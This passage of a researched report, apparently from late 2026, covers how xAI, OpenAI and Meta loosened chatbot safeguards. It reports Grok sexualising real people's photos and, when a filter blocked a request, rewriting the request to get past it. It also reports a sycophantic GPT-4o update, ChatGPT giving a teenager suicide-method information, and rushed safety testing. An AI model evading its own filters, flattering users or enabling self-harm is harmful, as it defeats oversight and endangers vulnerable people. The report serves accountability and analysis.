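The explanation about hacking is harder to defend, because AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* reports that simple, direct requests worked. Bouchaud also documented cases in which users had Grok sexualise pictures that teenagers had posted of themselves.

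Musk also defended the underlying policy, saying that with adult settings on, Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the US, much as an R-rated film does. A company can reasonably choose to allow this for adults, and many adults would welcome it. But allowing it does not require a tool that undresses real people, and most of the outrage was about photographs of real people.

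### Restrictions in stages

The first apparent admission was a post from Grok's own account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported the post on January 3. Because the chatbot writes that account's replies, the post does not establish that anyone at xAI had found or fixed anything.

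On January 8, X limited image generation through its Grok account to paying users. The number of images dropped sharply, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and the web version still produced graphic images for free, according to Futurism (2026). Virginia alleges that the limit raised X's revenue from in-app purchases by 18% in a single day.

On January 14, X announced that its Grok account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. xAI promised a similar block in the Grok app wherever such images were illegal. The measures largely worked on X, where the share of images that AI Forensics had put at 53% fell below 10% by January 13–14, according to its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The earlier limit probably helped. xAI managed this within two weeks of the surge, so it is hard to argue that the protection was technically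 infeasible in December.

Elsewhere the gaps were larger:

- Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account now ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits.
- The Post found that US users could still make the forbidden images in the Grok app. The Verge found that Grok still undressed men, according to Knobloch, in *Media report*.
- On January 19 AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine pictures of people it suspected were minors, and it flagged them to French regulators.
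- In early February Reuters got sexualised images even after telling Grok that the people in them had not consented, as IBTimes Australia's *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok Spicy Mode Deepfakes* recounts.

Removing the old images was slow too. According to Virginia's complaint, nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X a week or more later. Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women months after xAI's pledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In November 2026, Virginia's investigators used a test account to try Grok again. They say that when a filter blocked a request, Grok listed the words that had triggered it and wrote a new version that got past the filter.

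The company says that it acted promptly whenever "bad actors" found a way to misuse the tool, and that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. On the day the states sued, X's safety account promised to "keep testing and adjusting those protections as these abusers change tactics" (quoted in Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). SpaceX is also suing at least two people in the US for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one building models to detect abusive content.

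### What the company gained

The Post cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December. Grok rose into the top ten of Apple's free apps. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

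These figures show that xAI gained users, at least for a while, in the same weeks that the abuse peaked, so an executive who looked only at growth would have seen no reason to stop. They do not establish that people came to undress strangers in photos. Some may have come out of curiosity about the scandal, or because Musk was promoting a new Grok model at the same time. French prosecutors suspected that Musk had deliberately encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a report in Le Monde that Vergnolle links to, but this remains an allegation.

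### Regulators

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within weeks, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* records. In Europe the process has been much slower.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X on January 26, 2026, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). PPC Land explains that one issue is whether X sent the Commission a risk report before deploying the features. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published assesses Grok. One classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, both of which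 the law covers, though X may argue that Grok is a separate service.

The Commission had still not reached a decision when she wrote on December 3, 2026. It had fined X 120 million euros under the same law in December 2025, but that was before the scandal and for other failings. The fine is one of three so far, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The remedies X offered after the fine concern its advertising database and researchers' access to data, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

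Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation in January. By October it had gathered its evidence on how X assessed the risk of illegal content and handled users' reports, but it had not issued even a provisional finding. It could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok app, because the UK's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, so it negotiated restrictions on the app instead. The company blocked revealing images of real people, and later stopped UK users from making pornography with Grok or having sexually explicit conversations with Ani.

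The EU has also banned AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent, effective December 2, 2026. Minnesota passed a similar ban with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued to block the Minnesota law three days before it took effect in August, arguing that it violated free speech. A federal judge refused on September 4 to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had waited three months to sue, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*.

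### Courts

California's attorney general opened an investigation in January 2026, but Virginia and Oregon were the first states to sue. They rely on consumer protection law and mainly argue that the companies misled users by promising "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity while their product made both easy. Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, which could add up to a large sum because there are millions of accounts in the state. The city of Baltimore has brought a similar case.

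Virginia alleges that from September to December 2025, in the months before the scandal, xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house that collects them. It says over 90% were initially unusable to police because xAI had left out basic data about users and their locations. Some reports may concern pictures that users uploaded rather than ones Grok made. Still, if the allegation is true, xAI knew it had a serious problem with such material before it gave everyone on X an editing tool.

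More than a dozen individuals have sued as well. In California, a group of women who say that Grok produced sexual deepfakes of them have proposed a class action. In July the judge refused xAI's request to make them reveal their names, finding that they had reasonable fears of retaliation (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). In September a judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another proposed class action alleges that xAI used Grok's abusive images to train it further (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If the plaintiffs prove that, the harm extends to Grok's training, where the reversed labelling rule had already removed one barrier.

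xAI has had some success in Texas. It sued St. Clair there for bringing her own case in New York, which it says broke its terms of service, and in October a judge let its suit go ahead, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. Like the California rulings, this one concerns procedure and does not settle whether xAI is liable for the images. In Britain, where the member of parliament Jess Asato has sued, the company argues that obviously fictitious AI content cannot violate anyone's privacy.

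### The image team's end

According to a report by The Information, cited by Infobae, SpaceX cut about 60 jobs from the Grok Imagine team in November 2026 and kept only a small group to maintain the product. SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, had not confirmed the report. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) adds that SpaceX had reportedly ended the companions project in September.

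The reported reasons for the cuts were commercial. Video takes far more computing power than text, Grok Imagine trailed its best competitors, and management now preferred coding tools and agents. The image and video features stayed available, so the small remaining group presumably also has to keep the filters working.

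## Chatbots adjusted for engagement at OpenAI and Meta

Musk's favourite measure of Grok was how long people spent talking to it. OpenAI tracked how often people came back to ChatGPT, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worried that its chatbots were boring. Employees at both OpenAI and Meta warned about how the focus on engagement was affecting the chatbots, and managers at each company overruled them at least once.

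### How approval can wear down a safeguard

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it to answer people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write answers to many questions, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and increasing one signal's weight reduces the influence of the others.

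Suppose someone asks about a bad business idea. In this invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and safety but 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63. At 40%, the honest answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering answer scores higher once approval exceeds about 29% of the total. A developer can therefore train a model to flatter people by giving approval more weight, without deleting any rule against flattery.

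Choosing which version to release can also make a chatbot more flattering. Developers often train several versions of a model and give each to a small share of users (an A/B test). If the company then releases whichever version brings the most people back, it may pick the most flattering one, even if user approval played no part in training. Safety tests will prevent this only if they measure flattery.

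People return to a chatbot because it is useful, but also because they have come to depend on it, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish between these reasons. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the study in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The result doesn't prove that heavy use harmed anyone, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more, but it does mean that a company can't assume rising use is good for its users. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and its spokesperson said it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

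### The April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI later admitted that the model had also been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

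OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of the statement on OpenAI's user forum. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In a longer, unusually frank post-mortem published on May 2, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including ones to ChatGPT's memory and its use of recent data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

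OpenAI admits that it weakened a safeguard, though unintentionally. The Model Spec, the company's published rulebook for its models, discouraged sycophancy the whole time.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users and some high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The results of the automated behaviour tests and A/B tests looked good, but some of the expert testers who try each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

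OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite its testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". On Sunday night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to stop a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the figures looked good. It also promised a test for sycophancy and better notice of small updates. It said it had not announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle. But Altman, the chief executive, had posted on X that the update "Improved both intelligence and personality".

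### Who overruled the testers

The post-mortem doesn't identify anyone who made the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries came closer, reporting that staff called the new version HH and that it was one of a handful of candidates with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told them that in A/B tests users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much. Employees opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

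Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By then, he and his team treated the share of people who came back each day or week as an important measure. The reporters did not establish whether he, Altman or someone else made the final decision. OpenAI says it measures "usage patterns" in A/B tests, which fits the reporters' account, but the employees add that return visits counted in HH's favour.

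The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, that was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too "sycophant-y". OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lacked GG's gains in maths, science and coding. That decision is harder to excuse than the release of HH, because by then the company knew GG was sycophantic. HH was in use for only a few days, but a milder form of the same problem remained in ChatGPT for months. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which outside researchers found safer in conversations about mental health.

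The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had crises anyway, and no one can attribute these cases to a particular update. OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress at the time, so it could not have known how many people were affected.

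Some users found GPT-5 cold, which created a commercial problem for OpenAI. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is good evidence of commercial pressure on ChatGPT's personality, but it dates from six months after the HH decision.

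### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations about suicide with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the HH update, so it played no part in his death. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August. Fortune reported that, according to their original complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content.

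In October 2025 the family filed a *First Amended Complaint* through the law firm Edelson PC, making the more serious allegation that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm twice to keep users engaged. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, describes this as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The allegation is easier to check than most because OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and the complaint reproduces the older guidelines.

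| OpenAI document | The family's claim | The text |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| Model Spec, May 8, 2024 | OpenAI replaced refusal with an order to keep talking | Never encourage or enable self-harm; in mental health conversations, do not "change or quit the conversation" |
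| Model Spec, February 12, 2025 | OpenAI dropped self-harm from its "disallowed content" and merely urged care | Self-harm is not on that list, but the ban on encouraging or enabling it remains; "never change or quit the conversation" |

The family is right that the emphasis moved from refusing towards talking, but it overstates what the 2022 guidelines required. Someone who confides that he feels suicidal has not necessarily asked for content that promotes or depicts suicide, so the guidelines did not clearly require ChatGPT to turn him away.

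Edelson PC also argues that staying in the conversation became the "primary directive" in 2024. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) instead ranks the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm above the instruction not to quit the conversation. The ban is a rule, which users cannot override, while the instruction is a default, which generally gives way to rules.

The February 2025 change was smaller than the lawsuit suggests. OpenAI put the ban under a heading about taking "extra care in risky situations", but still classed it as a rule that no user or outside developer could override (OpenAI, 2025). In an accompanying example, ChatGPT refuses to name suicide methods and offers a crisis line instead. *News Alert* is therefore wrong to describe the ban as downgraded to taking care, and the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the sentence remained. TIME also noticed this when it covered the amended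 complaint.

The instruction to stay did become firmer, from "should not" to "should never". The 2025 text also gives an example of a bad answer, in which ChatGPT tells a suicidal user that it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. Such a rule is reasonable because a person who finally admits to suicidal thoughts and gets "I can't answer that" may take it as rejection and not try again.

ChatGPT's safeguards were weakest in long conversations. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. The complaint also cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports that GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in tests with single questions but scored 73.5% in tests with several turns. The newer test may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole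 drop. Still, an instruction never to leave the conversation keeps vulnerable people in long exchanges, where the ban on helping with self-harm is least reliable.

The dates are a further difficulty for the family, because ChatGPT did not necessarily begin to follow a rule on the day OpenAI published it. In the May 2024 version, OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documents it already used in training. In February 2025 it similarly cautioned that its live models did "not yet fully reflect" the text.

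According to *News Alert*, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January, when 1.6% contained self-harm language, to 300 a day in April, when 17% did. His family blames the February revision, but by their own account, ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with him in January. A worsening crisis could have caused the same rise without any change to the rules.

If the quoted conversations are accurate, ChatGPT also broke the rule that OpenAI had left in place. It gave Adam information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family know, which no version of the Model Spec allowed. Of the lawsuit's explanations for these answers, the better one may be that OpenAI's training and tests did not make the model follow the Model Spec over thousands of messages.

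### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, it blames his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice on suicide, according to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. It accuses the family of quoting the chats selectively, but the full logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check this claim.

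Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death. OpenAI's argument about its terms of service is much less persuasive, because the company had also published instructions for how ChatGPT should respond when a user brought up suicide. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the case with similar ones so that a single court could manage them. The group had 13 cases according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), but 12 according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Adam's case is not typical, since only two of the eight cases in the original request concerned minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal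 blog.

By July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, as Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits on October 16, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Swift expected the litigation to take years, so a jury may not hear the claim about the Model Spec for some time.

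Meanwhile, OpenAI has tightened its safeguards for teenagers. It now alerts parents in some high-risk situations, and on August 18, 2026, it launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds with stricter limits on self-harm and eating disorders. Elgan argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026) that by doing so the company admitted it can switch off harmful features whenever it wants. That is partly fair, but a limit that suits a 14-year-old can hinder an adult with good reasons to discuss the same subject.

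### The adult mode that OpenAI shelved

In 2021, OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content after a dispute over Replika, an app whose users fell in love with its chatbots. Some employees considered those relationships dangerous for vulnerable people, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. In the February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI said it was exploring a "grown-up mode" because many users and developers had asked for one.

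Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax its restrictions. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora*, he added that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". That is a reasonable position on fiction for adults, but it would have been more careful to consult experts before promising the feature. When the Times wrote about the plan weeks later, OpenAI had not yet asked its new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being.

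Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan inside the company, and OpenAI later fired her. The company says it did so because of a sex discrimination complaint against her, and that the adult mode had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*. Her objection and dismissal are well established, but any connection between them is only alleged.

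Investors were uneasy too. Grok's undressing scandal had just shown how damaging sexual content could become, and OpenAI already faced lawsuits over suicides. In March 2026, after missing its planned dates, OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by NDTV, OpenAI also wanted long-term research first on the effects of explicit material and on emotional attachment to chatbots. Both explanations could be true, and OpenAI may have been less concerned about users than about its business. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

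Altman, the chief executive, pushed to loosen a safeguard that some of the company's investors wanted to keep. Because he announced the plan months ahead, both groups of critics had time to object before anyone could use the feature.

### Meta's rules on romantic talk with children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages containing rules for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could acceptably do. The standards allowed a chatbot "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist.

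Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that such conversations with children should never have been allowed. It seems unlikely that several departments approved the examples by mistake, though careless reviewers do sometimes sign long documents they haven't read closely.

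The standards alone do not prove a reduction in safeguards, because that would require evidence of an earlier, stricter rule. Some of that evidence had come out in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, had pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' guardrails to make them more engaging, and that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. Reuters later reported, citing two people, that he had scolded managers for moving too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.

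### What the New Mexico filings added

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on its social networks. The lawsuit was not originally about chatbots, but it gave the state access to Meta's internal messages. Some of those messages, about AI companions, were included in a filing that became public in January 2026.

In those messages, from early 2024, Meta's child safety staff objected to chatbots designed for romantic role-play, particularly ones that played characters under 18. According to a summary of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed and preferred to present the matter as one of choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for a control to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI managers had refused and said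 it was Mark's decision.

Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking" documents. He pointed out that the same messages record Zuckerberg's view that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users, and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. His reply rules out the most extreme version of the charge, that Zuckerberg wanted sexually explicit chatbots for children, but it does not address the point about parental controls. Meta announced such controls in October 2025, and in January 2026, days before the messages became public, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

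In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and set civil penalties of $375 million. Meta said it would appeal. The decision concerned dangers to children on Meta's social networks and what the company had told the public about those dangers. A judge was to decide a separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about addictive social media. Neither jury decided whether the chatbot standards were lawful or whether Zuckerberg had loosened them, though news reports about "the Meta verdict" can give that impression.

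### How closely the evidence reaches the person in charge

The link is weakest in the Raine case. The family alleges that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported, and that investors it cannot yet name pressed for speed. Both claims concern the launch date. The family has no comparable evidence that Altman or an investor asked for the new wording on self-harm, so it infers the motive largely from the timing.

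OpenAI admits that it gave users' approval of the flattering update more weight than its testers' doubts. The reporting traces the work to Turley and his team, who answered to Altman, and explains why they cared about return visits. It doesn't show that Altman ordered the release, though he praised the new personality the day it went out.

The evidence at Meta points to someone more senior. In private messages at the time, which they had no reason to write with a court in mind, employees attributed a specific refusal to Zuckerberg. He also controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so nobody below him could have overturned his decision. But the messages are other people's accounts of what he wanted, and a manager who wants to end an argument may say the boss has decided when the boss has only expressed a preference.

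Only the adult mode comes with a public statement from the chief executive himself, and OpenAI has not released it.

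## Shorter safety testing and smaller safety teams

OpenAI released its April 2025 update, which flattered users, partly because none of the tests that could block a release measured flattery. A developer can also weaken the right tests by employing too few testers or giving them too little time. Outsiders struggle to detect this because a system card can list a test without including how long testers spent on it.

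### What testers do, and what they lose in a rush

Before a release, testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or automate AI research. They give it questions and tasks and compare its scores with those of experts or older models. In a human uplift trial, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the testers compare the results. Some developers also let outside organisations test a model early, or pay people who find ways past its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, covers all of these practices.

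A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. The model may have misread the instructions, or refused because of training that a determined user could undo. Testers therefore try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They rewrite the prompts, give the model better tools, or fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the task.

Repeating tests also takes time. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Five attempts have a 23% chance of producing at least one success, while fifty have a 92% chance. A team with time for only five will usually conclude that the model can't do the task. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reported a similar uncertainty about OpenAI's o1-preview. The model scored no higher than the best public models, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on its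 abilities.

A tight schedule also encourages developers to test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before they finished it. In its system card for o3-mini, OpenAI lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions it tested and warns that the released model's exact results may vary. This shortcut is reasonable if the last changes are small, but the testers have to trust that they are.

Developers also need time to act on test results. If testers find a serious problem three days before a launch, the company can add a filter, but it can't retrain the model without delaying the launch.

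### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework, and the testers had one week. In July the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited three people who said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

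OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the testing team, who spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week. He said this was enough but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it". His team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

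OpenAI therefore accepts that the tests took a week, and the dispute is over whether that was enough. The fallback is the best part of its defence, because it meant that a bad result could change what the company released. The party is less of a concern, since companies plan events early and the staff expected the model to pass. It is more worrying that the testing team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that the group would also have little time. If testing and review are both rushed, both could miss the same problem.

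No published evidence shows that GPT-4o's testers missed an ability that could cause a catastrophe. The serious complaints about the model came later and concerned its flattery of users and its conversations with them about suicide. More time spent testing whether it could help with weapons or hacking would not have revealed either problem.

Held said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

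### From months to days

Nine months after that promise, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its latest models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some now had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

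The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had committed to testing whether people could adapt its models for misuse, such as developing biological weapons. Doing this properly requires special datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts, and according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentions a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. This omission is stronger evidence than the number of days spent on testing, because anyone can check the report.

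Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI credited automated tests with much of the time saved and pointed out that no common standard requires fine-tuning. It also said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, though a former technical employee called testing checkpoints bad practice. In the replies that The Decoder reports, OpenAI defends the quality of the tests and does not dispute how long the testers had.

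OpenAI is partly right that automation saves time. Inventing a test can take months, while rerunning an automated one may take hours, so the drop from six months to a few days exaggerates the loss. But automation saves much less time when biologists have to read a model's answers or volunteers have to work through a task with the model's help. Testing the finished model is also feasible, since the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

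### Late and missing reports

Some developers also fell behind in publishing their results. The dates below come from TIME and two Fortune articles, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) and *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

| Product | Release in 2025 | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February | After 22 days | OpenAI said it had tested the product rigorously |
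| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Short card after 22 days, test details on April 28 | Google called the release "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | OpenAI said it would not publish one | OpenAI said it was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | None by August 29 | xAI did not answer Fortune; an adviser said it had run tests |

Google's case drew the most attention. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said on April 3 that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model left its experimental stage. But days earlier Google had released the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, because it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap". When the first card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune. The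 later document described "significant" though not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking. The public had been unable to read about those gains for nearly five weeks.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a pledge it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to "publicly report" its models' abilities and risks. Google, which had earlier called such charges "inaccurate", replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release.

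Whether Google broke the pledge depends on when the report was due. The parliamentarians asked the company to commit to a timetable, which suggests the pledge did not set a clear one. The delay violated the pledge's purpose more clearly than its wording. No published evidence connects the delay to pressure from Google's founders or investors, though the company was evidently in a hurry.

xAI had signed the same pledge. After it released Grok 4 without a report, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks wrote that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but he was right that nobody outside could tell. Some information did follow, and by November the Future of Life Institute was including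 Grok 4 in its comparison of dangerous-capability tests. Its 2026 index still found large gaps in xAI's testing, with no data on whether its models could automate AI research. It also found no procedure for deciding what happens to a release when a model crosses a danger threshold.

### OpenAI's superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means the specialised chips researchers need to train and run models, and a safety team without enough of it can't do its larger experiments.

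*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who said the team never got close to that share. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that vice president of research Bob McGrew delivered the refusals and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

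One source said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 and still kept its promise. This ambiguity makes a breach harder to prove and is a good reason to distrust a percentage promised without a schedule.

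The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, the week GPT-4o launched. OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. In the same month that OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised "rigorous testing" of models in development.

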